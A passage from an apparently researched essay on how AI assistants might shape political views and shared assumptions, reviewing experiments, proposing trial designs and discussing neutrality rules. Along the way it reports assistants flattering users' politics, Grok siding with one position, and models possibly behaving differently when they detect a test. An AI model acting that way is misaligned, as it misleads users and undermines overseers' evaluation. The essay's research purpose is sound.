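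An assistant can also adapt to politics that a user has never stated outright. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts for an invented Republican and an invented Democrat. They gave each account four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, either through the settings or in conversations that ChatGPT stored in its memory. They then asked eight other questions. When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security, school choice and term limits for Congress to the Republican whose opinions were in the settings, and electoral reform and clean energy to the corresponding Democrat. Answers about the effects of climate change and recent scientific discoveries were much the same for all accounts.

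The study is small, with only one answer to most questions. It measured similarity as the share of distinct words that two answers have in common, which did not distinguish the parties. Answers to the Republican under the two set-ups had an overlap of 0.23, while answers to the Republican and the Democrat had an overlap of 0.24. The evidence for tailoring is therefore in what the answers recommended. Answers to the Democrat were closer to those for an account with no stated opinions (0.31 to 0.32, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the Republican), so ChatGPT seems to have adapted to each user from a default that was nearer to the Democrat.

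ChatGPT was not always agreeable either. It stored the Democrat's support for diversity programmes after one message, but it gave the Republican counterarguments for about 20 messages and stored the opposite view only when the researchers told it to remember.

An assistant can also favour one side by agreeing with it more often. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the public instructions for X's "Explain this post" feature to have Grok comment on 78 posts about abortion. Grok seldom contradicted a post, but it supported the writer's position about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. The researchers traced this mainly to an instruction to offer insights that challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, they found no significant bias.

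Personalisation has a conservative effect of its own. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, assistants that learn only from their own user eventually preserve all the original differences between people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what happens when people's circumstances change. Each assistant in their model has a picture of its user's values, which it updates gradually, and it draws the user towards that picture. Because the picture is always somewhat out of date, the assistant draws people back towards what they used to think. Ignoring the influence of neighbours and random changes, their equations imply that

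distance behind circumstances = (v / w) × (1 + L / u)

where v is how fast circumstances change, w is how fast the person adapts, L is the assistant's pull and u is how fast it updates its picture. Suppose new circumstances call for views that move two points a year, and a person closes a fifth of the distance each year. On her own she would stay 10 points behind. With a pull of 0.05 and an assistant that updates its picture by a tenth each year, she would be 15 points behind.

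Tomašev and colleagues call the danger "value lock-in" and also describe a trap in which people keep using an assistant because it matches their values, even as both lose touch with the world around them. These results come from equations and simulations, but if they hold for real users, assistants could help preserve an existing order even without a common default, by keeping millions of people close to what they already believe. The warehouse worker would then get advice that fits her old view of pay, even after a bad year at work had given her reason to doubt it.

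### Did ChatGPT divide Reddit?

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) claim to have seen the divisive effect outside the laboratory. They analysed nearly 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on Reddit's largest political forum, and scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with speeches in Congress. Then they compared the three months on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They concluded that liberals had become more liberal and conservatives more conservative, while hostility had declined.

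A version dated August 2026, with the same title and authors, reports the same study, so it is not independent confirmation. In its summary, Wang and colleagues write that commenters "posted increasingly liberal comments" or increasingly conservative ones, not that the commenters themselves changed. This wording is a little more careful, because someone who pastes in a chatbot's reply may not believe it.

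The main result is also less secure than the number of comments suggests. The coefficients that Wang and colleagues report make it possible to work out how each group changed after 30 November in each winter:

| Authors | Change in 2021–22, before ChatGPT | Change in 2022–23, after ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

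Neither group moved much after ChatGPT appeared. The apparent polarisation comes from comparing that winter with the previous one, when both groups moved towards the centre. The way the study sorted authors could have produced that earlier movement. It classed them as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to 1 December 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Some people who happened to sound liberal that autumn would have sounded more average by January anyway.

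This would also explain why the effect was about four times as large among people who commented rarely, since it is hard to classify someone from a few comments. Wang and colleagues instead think these people were using ChatGPT, because their comments became longer and more predictable relative to the year before. They also found no polarisation when they tested false launch dates, but the sorting would create the appearance of polarisation mainly at the real date, because the sorting ended almost exactly a year earlier.

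Their evidence about individual replies doesn't have this problem. Replies that a detector classed as AI-generated agreed with the post they answered more than human replies did, whatever the replier's usual politics. Liberals sounded more liberal when answering liberals and more moderate when answering conservatives. ChatGPT's output seems to have matched the post being answered rather than the user's own politics, so its effect would depend on whom people talk to. In a forum where people mostly answer their own side, it would reinforce division. However, detectors make mistakes, especially with short texts, and the replies date from ChatGPT's first three months, since when it has changed a great deal.

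Hostility declined in these data, but the decline is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because it was roughly three times as large among frequent commenters, whose writing showed the least sign of AI use.

### Agreement beneath the arguments

The evidence for convergence and for tailoring could both be right if they apply to different beliefs. An assistant can flatter a user's views only if it has some clue to what they are. On partisan questions, users often supply one by mentioning a candidate or phrasing the question angrily. They rarely do so for an assumption they have never thought to question. A Democrat and a Republican who each ask for help with low pay might therefore get the same advice about meeting their manager, with more emphasis on fairness for the Democrat and on hard work for the Republican.

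Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study offers some support for this. When ChatGPT drew on stored memories, it recommended better education to both invented users as a way to improve America. It told the Republican that education would unite people around national history and values, and the Democrat that it would support democracy and social mobility. The Italian experiment on surrogacy found a similar pattern.

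This combination would fit Gramsci's theory well, since two parties can fight bitterly over abortion while both assume that most people will work for wages. A theory that can explain both convergence and division risks fitting any result, but the combined account would be wrong if heavy users with different politics also grew further apart in their views of work, family or debt. No study has tracked the same users' views on both partisan issues and these background assumptions.

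Some evidence suggests that the boundary between them is unstable. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT four political opinions for their Republican, but nothing about religion or family. When they asked how to improve the world, it inferred a broader outlook from those opinions and recommended traditional values and church programmes. As assistants remember more about their users, fewer questions may get the same default answer for everyone, and the standard answers may go mainly to people who have revealed little about themselves or have no settled view.

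That would help people who already dissent more than those who go along. A union member whose assistant remembers her membership might get excellent advice on organising, while a colleague who has never mentioned unions is told to list her achievements. But Gramsci thought dissent became politically important only when people worked out an alternative together. An assistant that agrees with each dissatisfied worker privately could make them all surer of their opinions without giving them a reason to talk to each other.

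## How hegemony by assistants could be measured

Suppose researchers found that heavy users of assistants complain about their pay as often as other people but rarely organise. A Gramscian could call this hegemony, because private complaints threaten nobody. If heavy users complained less, the Gramscian could say they had accepted the dominant outlook. If they went on strike and won a raise, the Gramscian could call the raise a concession. Critics object that a concept this flexible can explain any result, since both agreement and resistance can be counted as effects of hegemony.

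The objection applies to any interpretation that someone chooses after seeing the result. It is much weaker if researchers say in advance what each interpretation predicts. For example, complaining to an assistant might relieve frustration that would otherwise lead to action. If so, people randomly given an assistant should afterwards discuss pay with colleagues less often than people not given one. If they discuss it just as often, that interpretation is wrong.

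An experiment can test only what assistants add to hegemony, because all its participants grew up with much the same schools and newspapers. If assistants made no difference, Gramsci could still be right that hegemony holds the society together, but assistants would not be an important part of the explanation.

### Results that would count against each condition

Each of the six conditions for hegemony suggests something to measure and a result that would count against it.

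| Condition | What to measure | Result that would count against hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| A leading group | Whether an identifiable group benefits from the assumptions in default answers and can preserve or change them | The assumptions favour no group, or no group can influence them |
| A generalised outlook | Whether users of different classes and parties come to share the assumptions | Users move no closer to the assumptions than comparable people without the assistant |
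| Organisers | Whether the people who write the rules and rate the answers affect what assistants take for granted | New rules and new raters leave the assumptions as they were |
| Consent | Whether users keep a framing after learning what it left out | They drop it once they know the alternative and can choose it cheaply |
| Concessions | What the leading group gives up to keep people's support | It gives up nothing, or support doesn't depend on what it gives up |
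| Force in reserve | What happens to people who reject the outlook and act on it | They face no penalty, and the arrangement lasts anyway |

Testing the first condition requires a standard of comparison, such as advice from people who work for charities, banks and unions. If assistants suggested acting with others to deal with debt about as often as a charity's debt advisers do, it would be hard to argue that assistants present debt as an unusually private problem.

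A trial with users mainly provides evidence about the outlook and consent. Evidence about concessions and force has to come from company accounts, contracts and court cases. A large effect on users would therefore show influence but not hegemony. An assistant could make millions of people fonder of jazz, for example, without exercising hegemony.

### Keeping a record of the defaults

Researchers can't measure the effect of a default without knowing what it was, and they can't recover an assistant's past answers unless someone recorded them at the time. Most researchers who test for slant question a model once and publish a score. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that this is inadequate because assistants' answers change, disappear, differ between products and depend on the user.

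Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion than usual, then returned to its normal rate a week later. They don't claim to know the cause. A single test run that week would have misrepresented how often GPT-5 refused such questions that autumn.

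They recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times, because the answers vary even on the same day. Asking 100 questions 20 times each, for four kinds of user on six assistants, produces 48,000 answers, or about 2.5 million a year if researchers repeat this weekly.

Tests need to include different kinds of user because assistants adapt to what they know about a person. Agência FAPESP reports on a test of 21 models, of which 20 were left of the scale's midpoint when they knew nothing about the user. All 21 shifted towards the user's politics when given information about the user. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which other language models play users with various political personas and talk with ChatGPT and Grok. A model may also answer differently if it detects signs of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*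 (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor such systems are weakening.

### The experiment on X's feed

The best model for a long trial comes from social media. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice, run without the company's cooperation. The researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

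Switching on the algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, their opinions were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't measurably change.

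Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts by conservative activists and fewer by news organisations, and some users began to follow the activists. After seven weeks, even the chronological feeds of people in the switched-on group contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Long-time users of the algorithm had presumably followed similar accounts years earlier, and they kept seeing posts from those accounts after the algorithm was switched off.

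The result for switching the algorithm on is less secure than one from all 4,965 participants would be, because it comes from only the 1,206 who had deliberately chosen the less common feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar factors, but acknowledge that these users may also differ in personality. The experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so it doesn't show how long a newly acquired opinion lasts.

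A trial of assistants should, above all, recruit many people who have barely used one, though they are becoming hard to find. If researchers took ChatGPT away from people who had used it for three years, they might find no change even if it had influenced those people a great deal in the first few months. The trial's survey should also cover specific issues, since questions about party loyalty alone would have missed the effect of X's algorithm.

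### Chatbot trials that lasted a month

The closest equivalent for chatbots appears to be a British trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that made it behave as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

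After the month, people who had talked with the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 percentage points. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the difference was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Repeated use can therefore change a general belief even when a single conversation has no detectable effect, so short experiments probably miss some of the ways assistants influence people. But this belief was about AI itself, which daily chatbot users have more reason to reconsider than an unrelated topic such as wages.

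Kirk and colleagues also found that moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest one. The formula for pull assumes that users move further when the default is further from their own view, but a default too far from it might put them off. A trial could test this by using defaults of several strengths.

In a trial with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily conversations made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with other people, but only when the conversations turned personal. A trial measuring hegemony should therefore record whom people confide in as well as what they believe.

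### A trial of default values

A trial of default values would last at least six months and have three groups. Two groups would get the same model with different defaults. When asked about low pay, one version would first suggest meeting with the manager, and the other would first suggest comparing wages with colleagues. Both would be accurate and would help with whatever the user decided to do. The third group would get no assistant from the researchers.

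That third group would not be free of AI. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month trial, acknowledges that its control group may use other assistants and that people given an assistant may neglect it. The comparison between the two defaults is therefore cleaner than the comparison with the control group. It also gives a simple estimate of pull, the fraction of the distance to the default that use closes:

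pull = difference between the two groups' average views at the end / difference between the two defaults

Suppose the defaults are at 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, and the groups start with the same average and finish at 49.6 and 50.4. The pull over the trial is the 0.8-point gap between the groups divided by the 20-point gap between the defaults, or 0.04. A recession or an election during those months would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. The estimate includes any return towards old views during the trial. Another survey a few months after people stop using the assistant would show how quickly they return to their old views.

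A study that surveys the same people before and after they use an assistant also needs a control group, because regression to the mean can look like influence. Survey answers vary with mood and chance. Suppose the correlation between people's answers in two surveys is 0.8, the spread of answers stays the same, and nothing influences anyone in between. People who scored 20 points above average the first time will then score about 16 above it the second time, because chance contributed to their first score. People who scored 20 below will rise to about 16 below. If the assistant's default is near the average, users will seem to have moved a fifth of the way towards it, and a researcher would report a pull of 0.20 even though the assistant had no effect. A control group would show the same movement, so the researcher could tell that the assistant didn't cause it.

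Two experiments show why a control group is needed. Hewitt and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in the spread of opinions on American political questions after people discussed policy with a chatbot. But the difference from people who had discussed only travel was not significant (p = 0.07), so it is unclear whether the policy conversations caused the increase. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 981-person trial ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Every participant had used the chatbot, and the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

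### How many people

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, d, in standard deviations. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For two groups of equal size, this requires

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. A survey before the trial helps a great deal, because it lets researchers subtract differences that already existed. If the first survey has a correlation r with the last one, the number falls to (1 − r²) of its original size, which is 36% when r is 0.8.

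| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group | With a first survey (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.02 | 39,250 | 14,130 |

The proposed six-month trial would have three groups of 200 to 300 people each. With a good first survey, it could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.14 to 0.17. The effect of reading GPT-4o's default summaries of history once differed from that of reading Wikipedia's by 0.14, so the trial might detect an effect that accumulates but could easily miss one that doesn't.

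Real trials need more people than the formula gives. If a fifth of each group ignores the assigned assistant, an effect of 0.05 shrinks to 0.04, and the required group size rises from 2,260 to about 3,530. In the X experiment, 82% of the people who completed the first survey also completed the last. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 4,300 people per group, or nearly 13,000 in all.

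Even a six-month trial could miss a pull that moves users' views 5% of the way toward an assistant's defaults each year, which is large enough to matter over a decade. If the two groups' assistants have defaults 20 points apart and people's views have a standard deviation of 25 points, six months of such a pull would separate the groups by only half a point, or 0.02 standard deviations. Running the trial for a year with defaults 40 points apart would raise the effect to 0.08 standard deviations, which could be detected with fewer than 900 people per group if they were also surveyed at the start. If a trial finds no effect, its report should therefore state the largest pull it could have missed.

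Researchers also learn little about a shared outlook by assigning defaults to individuals, because workmates talk to each other. They could instead give everyone in a workplace the same default and compare workplaces. This takes more participants, because colleagues resemble each other and so each one adds less information. With 50 people per workplace and a correlation of only 0.02 between colleagues, the study needs roughly twice as many participants.

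### Asking about what people take for granted

To test for changes in common sense, researchers could describe a woman who earns too little, ask people what she could do, and count how many mention her colleagues. Whoever codes the answers should not know which assistant each person used. If the count differs between users of different assistants, the assistants have changed which options come to mind, even if everyone gives the same answer to a direct question about unions.

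Another approach comes from Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, computational social scientists who have tried to measure how common common sense is. CSSLab's *Researchers examine the self-serving fiction of 'objective' political news* explains that they measure both whether people agree with a claim and whether they know that others agree. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* says they analysed ratings from 2,046 people. In a trial of assistants, participants could say whether they agree that pay is between each worker and the boss, then estimate how many others would agree. If an assistant raised only the estimate, participants would not have adopted the belief, but those who disagreed would feel more outnumbered and might keep quiet.

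Researchers should also ask people where their views came from. The answers alone are a poor measure of influence, since most users of slanted autocomplete denied that it had affected them, but they are informative when people are randomly assigned to groups. If the groups' views differ and people credit their own experience, they have absorbed the assistant's framing without noticing. If they credit the assistant, they are treating it more like an expert whose advice they could reject.

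The most direct test of consent comes at the end, when people already have a view to keep or drop. Researchers would pick half of each group at random, explain how they had set the assistant's default, and present the options it had played down. If the difference between the groups disappeared among the people who were told, their views had depended on not knowing the alternative. If it remained, they would at least be consenting passively. Telling people before the conversation, as in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tests only whether they can protect themselves.

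This test is expensive because detecting that a difference has disappeared takes about four times as many people as detecting the difference itself. Participants might also change their answers to please the researchers. To help with this, the researchers could offer everyone a free session with an employment adviser some weeks later, alone or with colleagues, and record which they choose.

### Conversation logs and privacy

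Researchers running a trial also need to know what the assistants told people. Companies' logs would let them see this for millions of users and count how often real answers about low pay mention colleagues. Using public data, Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, had two language models classify users' messages in 4.30 million conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users mostly wanted information or help with documents, and a small minority of political exchanges contained an opinion.

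Zu warns against treating such records as surveys of attitudes, because the conversations are not a random sample and one of his three collections contains only conversations that users chose to share. His definition of politics covers public power and government but excludes office politics, so a question about asking the boss for a raise would probably not count as political. A search for political messages would therefore miss many of the conversations that matter most for common sense.

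Researchers may not get the companies' logs. Metaxa and Engler expect AI companies to be as unreliable about sharing data as social media companies have been, partly because the data could expose them to criticism. There are also good reasons for caution, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers. The proposed six-month trial would store only the topics of participants' questions and let them opt out of logging at any time. That protects participants, but a record that someone asked about pay doesn't show whether the answer mentioned a union. Software on participants' devices could check each answer for mentions of unions and send the researchers only a count. People who fear their employer would probably still be the least willing to install it, and their conversations about pay may be the most informative.

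## When such influence is objectionable, and what could constrain it

Even if a trial showed that an assistant had moved thousands of people towards the view that pay is a private matter, researchers could disagree about whether this was wrong. Teachers, parents and newspapers also change beliefs, and few people want them to stop. Gramsci himself wanted workers and peasants to build a hegemony, so he did not see hegemony as inherently deceptive.

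### Hegemony as education

Gramsci wrote that every relationship of hegemony "is necessarily an educational relationship" (*Selections*, p. 350). He had in mind relationships between rulers and ruled, between intellectuals and everyone else, and even between whole civilisations. He agreed with the educational thinkers of his day that a good teacher also learns from the pupils. In the same way, a philosopher who tries to change a culture gets a response that forces him to keep criticising his own ideas. Gramsci thought this could happen only where people had freedom of the press and of association.

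Elsewhere in the notebooks, Gramsci asked whether leaders want there always to be rulers and ruled, or want to create conditions in which that division is no longer necessary. By this standard, a leading group's influence is better the more it helps people manage without the group. He believed that Marxism would do this and that the Catholic Church did not. The comparison is too favorable to his own side, since communist parties that took power generally abolished the freedoms he had said good teaching required.

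Assistants are poor learners by this standard. A user can argue with one, and it may well concede the point, but her argument usually goes no further than that conversation. Companies learn from users' ratings, but a rating doesn't include her argument.

### Three tests

The Gramscian test for an influence is whose interests it serves and whether it leaves people better able to run their own affairs. This test can identify a harmful pattern that nobody planned. But somebody has to decide what people's interests are, and a theorist may end up deciding this for people who disagree.

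Another test, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is whether people are reasoning together. He holds that a speaker implicitly claims that her statement is true, that it is right by norms the listener could share, and that she is sincere. The listener can challenge any of these claims, and both people should be ready to change their minds. Habermas contrasts this kind of exchange with strategic action, in which one person uses words to steer another towards a goal chosen beforehand.

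Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots can't take part in such an exchange because they have no experience of the world to check a claim against, no social relationships to ground a norm, and no feelings to be sincere about. They may change an answer when a user objects, but they can't revise the rules they operate under. For example, if a developer bans certain words, the chatbot can't use them or contest the ban.

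Monti calls the resulting danger "linguistic value capture". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for what happens when a person with rich or half-formed values enters a setting, often an institution, that offers a simpler version of them, and the simpler version takes over her reasoning. A student who loves history, for example, may end up caring mainly about her grades. In linguistic value capture, an assistant supplies the words people use to work out what they want, and it can do this subtly, without reducing anything to a score. The warehouse worker might begin with a vague sense that the pay is unfair to all the workers. After months of advice about her "market value" and "making her case", she may have come to describe the problem in those terms.

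Monti also uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices. A company with this capacity dominates its users even while it behaves well, because they have no say in whether it continues to. This is a good reason to care who can change a default. The claim that assistants capture users' moral vocabulary is less well supported. Monti offers no direct evidence that assistants have narrowed users' vocabulary, and cites studies in which models' values vary erratically with language and context. Monti counts this unpredictability as a kind of arbitrariness, but it would also make an assistant less able to capture users' moral vocabulary.

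The liberal test is whether a person would endorse the influence if she knew about it and about the alternatives. Thaler and Sunstein similarly argue that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgment. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), the philosopher John Christman argues, roughly, that a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to hold it. But she has to reflect with the outlook she already has. If an assistant helped form that outlook, its influence may itself be the reason she approves of it.

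### A factual correction and a contested norm

Suppose the warehouse worker believes her employer can legally fire her for discussing pay with colleagues, and an assistant tells her that American law forbids this for most private-sector employees. She would almost certainly want to know, so the correction passes the liberal test. It also passes the Gramscian test, because it makes it easier for her to act with others. Monti's argument is harder to apply, because if the problem is that no assistant can reason with her as a partner, even a correct answer about the law is suspect. Under a more workable version, the test would be whether the assistant gives her reasons she can check elsewhere, such as a link to the statute.

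The Gramscian test can also count against correcting factual errors. If a worker believes that her company made record profits when it lost money, correcting her helps the managers in the next pay dispute, but hardly anyone would object to the correction on that ground. A statement that suits the powerful deserves checking, but if it is true, the fact that it suits them is no reason to withhold it.

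Now suppose that the assistant keeps treating pay as a matter between her and the boss. The tests look for different faults:

| Test | What would make the influence objectionable |
|---|---|
| Gramscian | Employers gain from the norm, and she becomes less able to act with her colleagues |
| Habermasian | The norm shapes every answer but never comes up for discussion |
| Liberal | She would reject the framing if she knew about it and had heard the alternatives |

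She might hear the whole case for organising and still prefer to negotiate alone, because she is faster than most of her colleagues and expects to do better that way. A liberal would then have no objection, but a Gramscian would still take her colleagues' losses into account.

Spreading a contested norm is not always wrong. An assistant that tells a young woman she may refuse the husband her parents have chosen takes a side on a question that divides many families. A Gramscian could welcome this because it gives her more control over her life, and a liberal could welcome it if the woman would endorse the norm on reflection. A follower of Habermas might agree with the norm but still object that a company on another continent had settled the question without hearing from anyone in her town.

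The liberal test is probably the best one for a single answer, because it lets the person affected judge the influence. Researchers can also approximate it by telling some participants in a trial what an assistant left out. But it is applied to people one at a time. A million users could each endorse the advice they got while a question disappeared unnoticed from public debate, and the other two tests are better at detecting that.

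### Rules that ask for neutrality

The most direct constraint is a rule against the assistant taking sides. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how such rules work in ChatGPT. A few hard rules, mostly about safety, apply to everyone. The rest are defaults, which users and the businesses that build on the model can override. The assistant may adjust its tone in response to hints, but it should depart from objectivity only when somebody explicitly asks. OpenAI's reason is that an explicit request makes the change in stance on the facts visible. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two of these defaults from an earlier version: to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

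OpenAI revised the rules on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the defaults on objectivity probably still work much as before. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in hard cases.

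As a value, human agency is closer than neutrality to Gramsci's idea of good teaching. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that took this seriously might well mention the colleagues. But OpenAI also added a default about following relevant social norms, and in a warehouse where nobody talks about pay, following the norm would mean not mentioning them.

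Anthropic has a similar goal. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the company's hope that people "across the political spectrum" will rightly see Claude as fair. Another essay, *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, objects that the constitution's ideals are universal in all but name. The constitution lists individual privacy, individual wellbeing and personal autonomy, but nothing comparable about building good communities, and it does not tell Claude to be good by the standards of the culture it is dealing with. The essay still rates Anthropic above other AI companies on this point. But a rule of respecting every local standard would leave the young woman with the unwanted husband to her parents' judgment.

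There is some evidence that neutrality rules work on partisan questions. Hall and his coauthors found that small changes to a prompt made models' answers more neutral, and OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec more closely on its own test scenarios. Neither result covers assumptions that Americans of both parties share.

Critics go further and argue that an assistant cannot be neutral. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI counts a well-structured plan as the right answer and an answer that begins with ethical questions as a violation. There are good reasons to help without a lecture, but a doctor who treats lung cancer would hardly call that response neutral. OpenAI itself accepts that questions like these have no single answer that everyone can agree on.

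Measuring people's opinions does not settle which default would be neutral. Suppose 80% of people hold a view that scores 30 on a 100-point scale and the rest hold one that scores 70. The midpoint between the camps is 50, the average opinion is 38 and the median is 30, and each could arguably count as neutral. Even a default of 50 would influence people, because under the simple model of pull it would draw the two camps together.

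The best reply is that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Nobody can write a perfectly neutral answer about low pay, but one that mentions both the manager and the colleagues leaves more options open than one that mentions only the manager. A rule requiring the more open answer would make sense even if perfect neutrality were impossible, though somebody would still have to notice which options were missing.

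### Disclosure

Companies can also disclose how they have shaped an assistant. Warnings about bias did little to protect people writing with slanted autocomplete, so disclosure probably works less through users than through journalists, rivals and researchers, who can compare a published rule with what the assistant does. OpenAI hopes that publishing the Model Spec will help people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. It also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That would rule out the secret instruction about unions in OpenAI's own products, but a business that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model does not make the same promise.

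Published rules describe what a company intends. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that the document omits some internal policies as well as product features such as memory. Anthropic similarly admits in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the text, and promises to report the differences. It wrote the document mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility, which makes it less useful to the public.

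The legal scholar Yuval Shany and his coauthors welcome the publication of Claude's constitution but see a possible conflict of interest. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes them asking how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic will affect its answers to researchers examining the company, or to users comparing Claude with a competitor. Outsiders could test for slant fairly easily in these cases. A more serious limit is that a company can't disclose a slant it doesn't know about. If the advice about pay leaves out colleagues because of the training text, nobody at the company may have noticed.

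Monti suggests that chatbots could show which training sources contributed most to an answer. That might help with unintended slant, since a worker who saw that the chatbot's advice came mainly from career columns could consult other sources.

### Values that users set

A user can already tell many assistants what she cares about. Doing so meets the liberal test more directly than any other constraint, because a preference she has written down is good evidence of what she endorses. But she can write down only what she has thought of, so a worker who has never considered organising will not ask her assistant to mention it.

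Settings may also change a model's answers less than users expect. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, telling a model that it was Chinese barely brought its answers closer to those of Chinese respondents. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study that compared four models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. Neither special prompts nor the local language removed the models' Western defaults, and the models did worst at simulating people who were poorer, less educated, female or young. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can drift noticeably from an assigned character within about eight exchanges. These were older models, and newer ones may keep to instructions better.

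OpenAI's October revision points towards assistants that need fewer explicit settings. According to Newsroom America, it explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to infer what a user wants. This is convenient for the user but makes it harder for her to tell which of her values she chose and which the assistant inferred.

### Public input into the rules

If a company's power over defaults is objectionable because users have no say in it, the obvious remedy is to give them a say. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. One rule in Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* asks for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides". This rule calls for neutrality but leaves open how many sides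 an issue has and who decides.

Public input can still correct for an unrepresentative group of raters. Ghosh and colleagues report that among the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 89% had been to university and 47% were between 25 and 34. But 1,000 Americans do not represent a billion users around the world. A vote is also not enough for Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in a real discussion. A deliberative poll comes closer to this standard than an online survey.

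OpenAI writes that it has made many changes to its rules in response to public feedback and that any employee can propose one, but a group of its own staff approves the final text. Users have some influence over the rules, but no vote and no way to appeal.

A Gramscian would add that a survey records existing common sense. If most respondents already think of pay as private, they are unlikely to propose a rule about mentioning colleagues. But every election has the same limitation, and it is a better argument for discussion before the vote than for not asking people at all.

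### Several voices in one interface

An assistant could show several answers instead of looking for one acceptable answer. Ghosh and colleagues set out a research agenda for this in October 2026. They argue that chatbots discourage thinking, narrow people's beliefs and hide cultural differences, and that they do all three by giving a finished answer in a single authoritative voice. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond side by side, and the user can change how many there are and how much they differ. The researchers borrow ideas from multiplayer games, where a party often has three to five characters and each role sees only part of the situation.

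For the warehouse worker, the most useful voices would differ in their interests as well as their temperaments, as a personnel manager, a colleague, a union organiser and an employment lawyer do. An Optimist and a Skeptic could disagree at length about her chances with the manager without either mentioning her colleagues.

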